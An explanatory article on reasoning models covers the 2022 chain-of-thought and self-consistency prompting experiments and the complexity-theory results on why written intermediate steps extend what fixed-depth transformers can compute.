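# Reasoning models and the jump in AI capability from intermediate steps

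## What a reasoning model is

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. These written steps are called the model's chain of thought. An answer given without them is a direct answer. The first widely released reasoning model was OpenAI's o1. Its preview version came out on 12 September 2024, and Willison (2024) described it that day in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Less than two years later, Raschka (2026) called reasoning models a standard part of new releases in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*.

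Reasoning models have also changed where progress comes from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes earlier gains largely to bigger models and more computation in the first stage of training. Since January 2025, they write, more of the improvement has come from later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use. They find these gains most pronounced in mathematics, coding and science. Writing out intermediate steps helps because of how a language model produces text.

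### Tokens and forward passes

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a number can be one token or several. At each step the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *Pourquoi une IA ne répond jamais deux fois pareil*, an explainer on the French technology site Clubic, uses the example of a sentence that begins "The cat sleeps on the". The model might give 40 per cent to "sofa", 30 per cent to "rug" and 20 per cent to "bed", with the remaining 10 per cent spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and repeats the process.

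One run of that calculation, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token, is a forward pass. The text goes through a fixed stack of layers, and an ordinary model cannot send a hard word round the stack a second time. The cost is easy to estimate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts it at roughly

C ≈ 2N + 2 · n_layer · n_ctx · d_model

operations per token. N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), n_layer the number of layers, n_ctx the length of the text in tokens, and d_model the width of the model, meaning how many values represent each token inside it. The 2 in front of N stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still counts the same way. The other term pays for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to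 the ones before it. It stays fairly small as long as the text is shorter than about twelve times the width. A model with ten billion parameters therefore spends about twenty billion operations on a token, whether the token is "the" or the answer to a hard problem.

The token then becomes input. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, calls this auto-regressive: the model takes in the symbols it has already generated when it generates the next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

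S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_0 is the user's question, M is one forward pass together with the choice of a token, and ⊕ means "append". Nothing else carries over from one pass to the next. In practice the software does store some internal results to save time, but as Levy and colleagues point out, that store holds nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval there is time to read the board and add a single word. Anyone in that position would start writing down partial results, because the board is the only place where they survive.

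### One problem, two ways

A baker fills 17 trays with 24 rolls each and sells 289 rolls. How many are left?

A model that answers directly has to produce "119" right after reading the question. Many models treat a three-digit number as a single token, in which case the layers have to do both the multiplication and the subtraction before the model outputs anything. A ten-billion-parameter model gets no further passes after it has read the question.

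A model that writes steps might produce this:

17 × 20 = 340
17 × 4 = 68
340 + 68 = 408
408 − 289 = 119

That is around thirty tokens, depending on how the model splits text, so about thirty forward passes and 600 billion operations. (Reading the question takes the same computation either way.) Computation has gone up thirtyfold, but the input has changed too. When the model subtracts, it can read the "408" it has already written, so no single pass has to get from 17 and 24 all the way to 119. Thirty tokens of small talk would take as many operations without providing the 408. Mistakes also carry forward, so if the model had written 398 in the third line, a correct subtraction would have given 109.

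Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. One way to use more of it is to generate a longer chain of thought. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, also describes sampling several lines of reasoning and keeping those that agree, and searching explicitly through partial solutions. Many reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, a chain of thought can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning and the other 162 for the answer.

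### Where training comes in

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the true next token more probable. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In part of post-training, the model learns to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs that are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as a known answer or a program test. When they come from an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning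 with verifiable rewards.

The baker's problem could be used to train a reasoning model. The model writes many attempts, and a program checks whether the last number in each is 119. Training then raises the probability of the chains of thought that ended in 119, without anyone having to grade the intermediate steps.

The boundaries between the stages have blurred. *RLP* (2025) describes a way to use reinforcement learning during pretraining. The model writes a short chain of thought before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text, and the reward is how much the thought raised the probability of the actual next token. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that chains of thought were already present in the pretraining data of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1. Pretraining may therefore include a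 good deal of written reasoning, which makes it harder to tell what the later reasoning training added.

### Prompted steps, trained steps and explanations

Any chat model will show its working if the user asks, but the request only adds to the model's input and doesn't change its parameters. According to an article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, good prompts helped models such as the original GPT-4 reason somewhat better, but the returns diminished sharply as the chain of thought grew longer. Reinforcement learning does change the parameters. Epoch AI says that models trained this way generate long chains of thought, and that the extra length predictably improves the result.

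Not all definitions make this distinction. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a "reasoning system" by its output, as a system that generates intermediate steps before its final answer, so GPT-4 with a suitable prompt would qualify. Defining a reasoning model by its training is stricter. It separates models trained to reason from models only prompted to do so, which behave differently when they can write more before answering.

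It also means that a reasoning model doesn't have to reason every time. Some recent models from the French company Mistral answer directly by default and write a chain of thought only when a developer switches it on, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, in its documentation for Inspect, a program for testing models. When a model does reason, it generates the chain of thought in the same way as the answer. The essay *what is reasoning* shows with gpt-oss, a model family from OpenAI, that software uses special marker tokens to detect where the reasoning stops and the answer begins.

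An explanation that follows an answer differs from reasoning that leads to one, though the two can look the same on the page. Bengio and colleagues give two responses, both adapted from real ones, to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning first answers "sugar cube" and then justifies it line by line, explaining that a sugar cube is white but looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning system first goes through the clues and tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle. It rejects the pencil and the candle because being high up or drowned has little to do with how people make or use them, and answers with a coffee bean.

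Text can help a model find an answer only if it comes before that answer. When the first system wrote its defence, "sugar cube" was already part of its input, so the defence could not have helped it find the answer. Each further token had to continue a text that contained the wrong answer, although a model can write "wait, that is wrong" halfway through and start again, and the text that follows can then help it find a new answer. In the second response, the candidates came before the choice, so they could affect it. Word order alone doesn't show whether they affected it in the way an English reader would suppose, which is the question of faithfulness.

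### The tests

Four tests recur in the evidence on reasoning models.

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems in words, much like the one about the baker.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong secondary-school students, with fifteen problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level, which skilled people from other fields mostly get wrong even with a web search.
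- ARC-AGI is a family of puzzles, each with its own new rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples or, in the latest version, by trying things in a small interactive world.

A program can mark all four tests, which makes scores easy to compare but also means that the tests resemble the tasks on which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works best. Epoch AI expected reasoning models to improve much faster on problems with answers that are easy to check than on most paid work, such as video editing, where good feedback is slow or expensive. A large gain on AIME is therefore weak evidence of a large gain in video editing.

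### What "step change" could mean

People who call reasoning models a step change in AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The claim of a jump could be about the level of capability, meaning that scores rose suddenly when reasoning models arrived. The cleanest evidence would be two models that differ only in whether they had reasoning training, and whose scores differ by much more than those of successive releases usually do. Such a rise can be a one-time event.

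It could also be a claim about speed, that scores now climb faster year after year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability index used to rise 10 points a year. A single jump of 5 points on top of that trend gives a gain of 15 after one year and 35 after three. A lasting acceleration to 15 points a year also gives 15 after one year, but 45 after three, so one year of data is not enough to distinguish them. There was a reason to expect acceleration early on. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Spending on reinforcement learning could therefore grow many times over, and Erdil predicted faster progress in 2025 partly for this reason. But this reason holds only until that spending catches up with the rest of the training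 budget.

The claim could also be about price: reasoning models give users a new way to pay for better performance. Developers used to get better answers mainly by training a better model. With a reasoning model, a user can pay for a longer chain of thought from the same model, so its test score varies with reasoning effort. This could be true even if the best scores kept rising at their old pace. How new this is remains debatable. Epoch AI notes that two of its researchers, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, identified five methods in 2023 for trading computation in training against computation in use, and it regards reasoning models as continuous with such innovations. If the claim is about price, the thing to measure is how much each extra unit of thinking improves performance, and how soon the improvement stops.

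## The 2022 experiments with step-by-step prompts

Well before any company released a reasoning model, researchers knew that intermediate steps help language models. Most of the early evidence comes from four papers from late 2021 to May 2022, written largely at Google.

### Scratchpads

The language models of 2021 could write short programs but often could not work out what those programs would output. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed these failures partly to asking for the answer directly, which requires the model to compute it in one forward pass. They kept the model's design and added a scratchpad, a stretch of text for intermediate results, between the question and the answer. They then fine-tuned models (trained them further after pretraining) on examples with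 the scratchpad filled in. For 29 + 57, the training text showed each step of column addition before the answer, 86: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0.

Researchers trained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models trained to write out intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" could solve the problems, while even the largest model trained on answers alone could not. On numbers of nine and ten digits, the models without scratchpads failed completely, while larger models with scratchpads continued to do better than smaller ones.

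A scratchpad also adds information to the training data, which might have been the real cause of the improvement. To check, Nye and colleagues took models trained with scratchpads and trained them again to answer directly. The earlier training gave no significant benefit. Training on the steps was apparently not enough, and the model had to write them out when answering.

But the method needed a lot of data. In another experiment, a model with about 137 billion parameters predicted the output of Python programs by first writing down each line that ran and the value of every variable after it. With 374 training tasks, this scratchpad model solved 5.1 per cent of the test tasks, while a model that answered directly solved 10.3 per cent. After the researchers added about 17,000 programs that the model had generated, the scratchpad score rose to 17.3 per cent and the direct score fell to 5.1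 per cent. Further data raised the scratchpad score to 26.6 per cent. A computer can record every step of a Python program automatically, but for most problems a person would have to write the steps.

### Eight worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a prompt instead of further training. They wrote eight arithmetic problems with short solutions and put them in the prompt before the new question. Language models tend to continue patterns, so the model wrote its own solution before giving an answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, then gives the answer. The comparison prompt also contained example questions, but with answers only, so the two prompts differed only in the reasoning.

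With the eight solutions in its prompt, PaLM 540B, Google's largest language model at the time, went from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent on GSM8K. That was slightly above the previous best of 55 per cent, achieved by a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the task together with a second model trained to check its solutions. Smaller models gained little or got worse, as these GSM8K scores show (the GPT-3 sizes are presumed).

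| Model | Parameters | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The small models wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, PaLM 62B tripled its score, so their conclusion that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters is too strict. Size also didn't fully determine the gain, since LaMDA, another Google model, was more than twice as large as PaLM 62B and gained much less.

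The gains also depended on the problem. On arithmetic problems that take a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1 per cent with or without step-by-step prompts. On MultiArith, a set of problems that take several operations, its score rose from 42.2 to 94.7 per cent with them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its score rose by less than two points. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) later found the benefit mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

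### What the controls rule out

A chain of thought includes the calculation, gives the model more tokens to work with, and brings up facts related to the question. Any of these might explain the gain without the reasoning mattering much, so Wei and colleagues tested each separately. The figures below are for LaMDA 137B. The task in the right-hand column is to join the last letters of two names, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn".

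| What the model writes | GSM8K (%) | Last letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | not tested |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 77.5 |

Asking for an equation alone did not help on GSM8K, which suggests that the benefit came from more than stating the calculation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of table tennis and 25 per cent more in the next 20. Asked for only an equation, LaMDA took 25 per cent of the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points, and answered 6. When it wrote sentences, it worked out 5 points for the second half and 9 in total. The words seem to have helped it find the right calculation from the story. On an easier set of problems, where the equation can be read almost directly from the question, equations alone raised the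 score from 43.2 to 50.1 per cent, and full reasoning raised it to 57.9.

The dots test whether extra tokens help regardless of their content. The model wrote as many dots as the equation had characters, which gave it more forward passes but no intermediate results to read back. Its score did not change, which rules out extra tokens alone as the explanation for the improvement from step-by-step prompts. The result is weaker evidence about whether dots could ever help, because a row of dots as long as an equation is usually shorter than a full chain of thought, and nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots.

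One experiment put the reasoning after the answer to test whether worked solutions help only by activating relevant knowledge in the model. The prompt contained the same solutions, but the model had to give its answer before writing any steps. This did not improve results on GSM8K, and LaMDA got every problem wrong on the last-letter task. The steps have to come before the answer, as in the riddle with the sugar cube.

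LaMDA gained under eight points on GSM8K, so there was little room for the controls to differ from one another. The last-letter results, with 77.5 per cent against single figures, are more convincing evidence. The exact wording of the examples mattered less. When two co-authors wrote their own solutions to the eight problems, LaMDA scored 15.5 and 17.6 per cent on GSM8K.

### "Let's think step by step"

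Worked examples might still have taught the model how to solve the problems. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed them in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. They then fed the question and the resulting text back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get a final answer.

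Adding this sentence raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the same model scored 15.6 per cent when given eight examples with answers alone, and 48.7 per cent when the eight examples included reasoning. One general sentence therefore achieved most of the improvement that the worked solutions had. Since the sentence contains nothing about arithmetic, the model must already have been able to write useful steps, and the prompt got it to do so.

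The sentence helped only if it asked for reasoning. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen openings on MultiArith. "Let's think like a detective step by step" scored 70.3 per cent and "Let's think" scored 57.5, but "Don't think. Just feel." scored only 18.8 and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5, about the same as no opening. Asking for reasoning did not improve results on commonsense questions, and on CommonsenseQA the score fell from 68.8 to 64.6. The model also sometimes reached the right result, kept writing unnecessary steps, and changed it to a wrong one, which cannot happen in a direct answer.

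### Taking a vote

In these experiments the software took the most probable token at every step, so each question produced one chain of thought, and one slip could ruin it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the software pick tokens at random instead, so that the same question leads to different chains. Their method, self-consistency, generates many chains, ignores the reasoning, and takes the most common final answer. If m chains end in the answers a₁ to a_m, the method chooses

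argmax_a Σ 1(a_i = a)

where the sum runs over all m chains and 1(a_i = a) is 1 when chain i ended in answer a, and 0 otherwise. In other words, it counts votes.

Take the baker again, who fills 17 trays with 24 rolls each and sells 289. Five chains might go like this:

- 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408 rolls, and 408 − 289 = 119.
- 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, so 408 rolls, and 408 − 289 = 119.
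- 340 + 68 = 398 (a slip), and 398 − 289 = 109.
- 17 × 25 = 425, minus 17 is 408, and 408 − 289 = 119.
- 17 × 24 = 408, and the chain stops there, forgetting the rolls sold.

The votes are three for 119, one for 109 and one for 408, so the method returns 119. Voting helps here because several correct routes lead to the same number, while the two mistakes led to different numbers.

Voting among several chains of reasoning corrects random slips but reinforces a shared misunderstanding. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40 per cent of the time and the vote is among five independent chains. If no two wrong chains agree, the right answer needs only two votes and wins about 66 per cent of the time. If all the wrong chains make the same mistake, the right answer needs three votes and wins only about 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking once.

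The mistakes must have varied enough for voting to help, because voting over 40 chains took PaLM 540B from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, went from 60.1 to 78.0, while the much weaker UL2 only went from 4.1 to 7.3. Kojima and colleagues combined voting with their one-sentence prompt and got PaLM 540B to 70.1 per cent, compared with 12.5 when it answered directly. All of the difference came from test-time compute, which meant paying for dozens of chains per question. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it works much better for numbers than for essays.

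### Why prompting reached a ceiling

A prompt can only bring out the kinds of steps that the model has already learned to imitate from text that people wrote for other people. Such text mostly presents finished solutions, without the false starts and checking that came before them. The eight examples in the 2022 prompts likewise worked straight to the answer in a few sentences each. Pretraining had rewarded the model for predicting the next word of such explanations, whether or not its own steps would lead to a correct result.

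The voting experiment shows this effect. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the chains to which PaLM assigned higher probability. After adjusting for length, this scored 74.1 per cent, no better than the plain vote. PaLM gave nearly the same probability to all its chains, and the researchers concluded that it could not distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions. Correcting the arithmetic also made little difference. When Wei and colleagues had a program redo the calculations in PaLM's chains, its GSM8K score rose by less than two points. They also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and found that 54 per cent showed a misunderstanding of the problem or made no sense, while the rest had smaller faults, such as a missing step.

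Nye and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that reinforcement learning could get past this by rewarding correct answers, but rewarding them less when the scratchpad was longer. Developers of reasoning models later adopted the reward for correct answers, but their models' chains of thought became long.

Step-by-step prompts help less once models reason without being asked. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and took 20 to 80 per cent more time. Worked examples can even lower scores. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested Mathstral, a small mathematics model from 2024 whose training had included many step-by-step solutions. It scored 83.8 per cent on GSM8K with the question alone and 86.1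 with "Let's think step by step", but at most 74.2 with worked examples from the dataset. The researchers suspect that copying the examples' style and format distracts the model from the problem.

The 2022 size threshold hasn't held up either. In the same tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, rose from 67.3 to 81.4 per cent with the one-sentence prompt, whereas PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version had gained nothing from eight worked solutions. Pushkin and colleagues point out that developers now train even ordinary chat models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning. The phrase is still used, mostly out of habit. According to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), DeepSeek and Alibaba still officially instruct users of their reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, to add "Please reason step by step" to mathematics problems.

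## Why written steps let a model compute more

The 2022 experiments showed that steps improve an answer when they come before it, but not why a model needs them. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation different problems require, provides part of the explanation. A puzzle with cups illustrates the argument.

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in positions 1 to 5. Someone swaps the cups in two positions, then in another two, and so on. The task is to say where each cup ends up. Mathematicians call this composing permutations, where a permutation is a rearrangement of a set of objects. Six swaps might go like this.

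| Swap | Positions | Cups in positions 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | A D E C B |
| 6 | 4 and 5 | A D E B C |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap, so the thousandth row would be no harder to work out than the first. This is also true for a model that writes down the arrangement after every swap. At swap 6, it can read "A D E C B" in its own output, exchange the last two letters and ignore everything earlier.

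### Answering without the table

A model that answers directly has to work out "A D E B C" from the list of swaps without writing any of the rows in between. It can't just count how often each swap occurs, because the order matters. Doing swap 2 before swap 1 gives E A C D B instead of B E C D A.

Each layer of a transformer works on the whole list at once, though, so the model doesn't have to go through it swap by swap. Some layers could merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while also merging 3 with 4 and 5 with 6. The next layers could merge the results. Each round roughly halves the list, so six swaps take three rounds, 1,000 take ten and a million take twenty. But a model has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the layers allow. Nobody knows a method that handles lists of every length in a fixed number of rounds.

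The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve tracking problems of this kind if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A model with dozens of layers may therefore be deep enough, in principle, to handle very long lists, so the argument does not show that it must fail at 30 swaps.

The puzzle uses five cups because permutations of four or fewer have a simpler mathematical structure that allows fixed-depth shortcuts. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) states that any other tracking task in the same family can be converted into a permutation problem with five or more items. A fixed-depth method for the cups would therefore work for all of those tasks.

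### Circuits of fixed depth

To make the argument precise, theorists compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of gates that take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results and define two classes of problems:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates.
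- TC0 contains the problems they can solve if they also have majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

In both classes, a gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, but the depth must stay fixed as the input grows. Majority gates add power because AC0 circuits provably cannot compute a majority or determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

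The class that limits a transformer depends on its precision, the number of binary digits it uses for each internal number. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers directly can solve only problems in AC0 if its precision is constant. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit is TC0, because averaging over more and more tokens requires majority gates. These limits hold for any parameter values, so better training can't remove them.

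A third class, NC1, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length but limits each gate to two inputs. A circuit of this kind can solve the cups problem by merging the swaps in pairs. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can directly solve the cups problem for lists of every length.

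### How many steps are enough

How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared the number of steps t(n) with the length n of the input, and proved among other things that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The right side is the set that a transformer can solve with about t(n) written tokens. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine. A Turing machine moves along a tape and writes symbols on it. The transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the tape's contents from the tokens. It adds up the machine's past moves to find the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written at that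 step.

| Steps | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Linear | 1,000 | Also everything a finite-state machine can do |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 (n²) | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and moves from one to the next as it reads each symbol. The cups are a finite-state machine with 120 states, one for each arrangement, so a linear number of steps is enough to track them. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

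Chains whose length grows only logarithmically with the input add so little because a shallow circuit can try all of them. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form 1,024 possible chains, and a wide circuit can test them all at once and keep the one that fits. For 1,000 such tokens, the number of possible chains has 302 digits, far too many chains to test this way. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that, above logarithmic length, even a small increase in the number of steps strictly increases what a transformer can compute.

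The positive results of Merrill and Sabharwal assume a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention, which ignores some tokens and weights the rest equally. More recent work has removed part of this idealisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in practice, can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be as long as necessary.

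### Problems that resist parallel work

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result in terms of circuits. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and constant precision can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Its width has to grow with the logarithm of the input length so that it can tell positions apart. Each token holds the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, attention fetches the two values it needs and a later part of the layer combines them. Once a value is in the text, the model can use it from its first layer onwards.

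For constant precision, the cups result does not depend on an unproven conjecture. If every entry in the list either swaps positions 1 and 2 or does nothing, the final arrangement shows whether the number of swaps was odd, which no AC0 circuit can compute.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four kinds of problem. One was composing permutations of five objects, each permutation written as five numbers. Some models learned to write the result after each permutation. Others had the same intermediate results as training targets but never wrote them or read them back. This comparison checked that any benefit did not come from the extra information in the training data. Without written steps, accuracy on permutations stayed mostly around 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. The models that wrote the steps solved the task well.

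Two of the other problems were also serial: repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a prime, and working out the output of a circuit gate by gate. Written steps also helped a lot on these, especially for models with few layers. The fourth problem was adding a list of numbers and keeping the remainder, which a transformer can do in parallel. Shallow models could do this without written steps if the list was not too long. The benefit was therefore largest on the serial problems, as the theory predicted.

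### Arithmetic

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to two school mathematics tasks, evaluating expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. To keep the numbers small, they worked with remainders after division by a prime. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can directly answer either task at every length. Yet a five-layer transformer of constant width can evaluate an expression by rewriting it repeatedly, with one fewer operation each time. Four layers are enough for the equations. The researchers explain this by "effective depth", the length of the path from question to answer, which grows with every token.

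In their experiments, three-layer transformers that wrote steps were nearly perfect on both tasks and on two standard programming exercises. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60 per cent, even with up to five layers, and their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got longer. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well with 16 to 18, which suggests that it had learned the individual step and could keep repeating it.

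Some arithmetic falls outside the limit on direct answers. Multiplying two numbers, such as the baker's 17 × 24, is in TC0, so a transformer of fixed depth can in principle do it directly. Even so, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) cites extensive experiments in which transformers had trouble multiplying numbers of several digits. If written steps help with such multiplication, the TC0 limit cannot be the reason.

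### What the proofs leave open

These theorems all show what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, but training may never find that setting. Feng and colleagues say their theory does not address how well a model generalises from the solutions it sees. Their experiments show that training can find the step-by-step method, but they used small models trained only on the tasks being tested, with a million worked solutions for each dataset.

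Large reasoning models do not reliably track long lists of swaps either. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on documents describing 1,000 room swaps, a version of the cups puzzle. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning, and five solved at most one. In theory, a chain of steps that grows in proportion to the number of swaps is long enough, but a model that gets each swap right 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all 1,000 right only about 37 per cent of the time.

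The TC0 limit is also weaker than it seems, because it is still unknown whether TC0 is smaller than P. If the two are equal, a wide enough transformer could directly answer any question that can be solved with a chain of polynomial length. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without assuming that TC0 and P differ, that a transformer with L layers needs a width that grows polynomially with the input length to apply L functions in sequence, and that one additional layer makes the task exponentially easier. It also gives a task that becomes exponentially easier with a chain of thought. Both tasks are specially constructed, however, and the proof does not settle the cups problem at logarithmic precision.

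Transformers have this limit because they gave up the internal memory that a recurrent network updates after each token, which lets them process all the tokens of a text at once. That kind of memory suits the cups problem, and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes a related network that learned to compose permutations with a single layer. Transformers do have an advantage when they write out steps. Feng and colleagues proved that recurrent networks of constant size cannot use the same written steps to solve either of the mathematical tasks they studied. Models can also add serial steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyses models that do this by reusing their layers in a loop, a form of latent reasoning.

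### Dots instead of words

The row of dots that Wei and colleagues tried in 2022 did not help LaMDA. The theory suggests that this is because dots let a model do more computation in parallel but add no further steps in sequence. No dot depends on the result of an earlier one, so the model can process them all at once. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman looked for problems where more parallel computation would be enough.

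One task is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, with each digit added separately and only the last digit of each sum kept. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three items do, because their digits add up to 10 in both columns, which leaves 0 in each. A model can use one dot for each pair of items. At each dot, it adds up that pair and looks for a third item that brings the sum to zero. At the answer token, it only has to check whether it found one at any dot.

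Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on this problem. With twelve items in the list, it scored 100 per cent when dots came before the answer. A version that answered directly scored 66 per cent, close to chance, even though it had trained for five times as long. The researchers then froze the trained layers and retrained only the last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, which is evidence that the dots held useful intermediate results. On a second task, accuracy was 93.6 per cent with dots, 95.1 with written steps and 78.7 with direct answers.

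Models trained only on examples with dots did not learn to use them this way, and their accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent on lists of fourteen items. Accuracy reached 100 per cent on lists of twelve when half the training examples showed the sum of every pair, so that the model could learn a method that also works in parallel. When later steps in the examples depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning, the models failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine runs.

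*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers of fixed depth with a polynomial number of blank tokens, such as dots, can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If the usual conjecture is true, these transformers therefore can't solve the cups problem for lists of every length, even with dots. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that, within that limit, dots still let transformers solve problems they otherwise could not.

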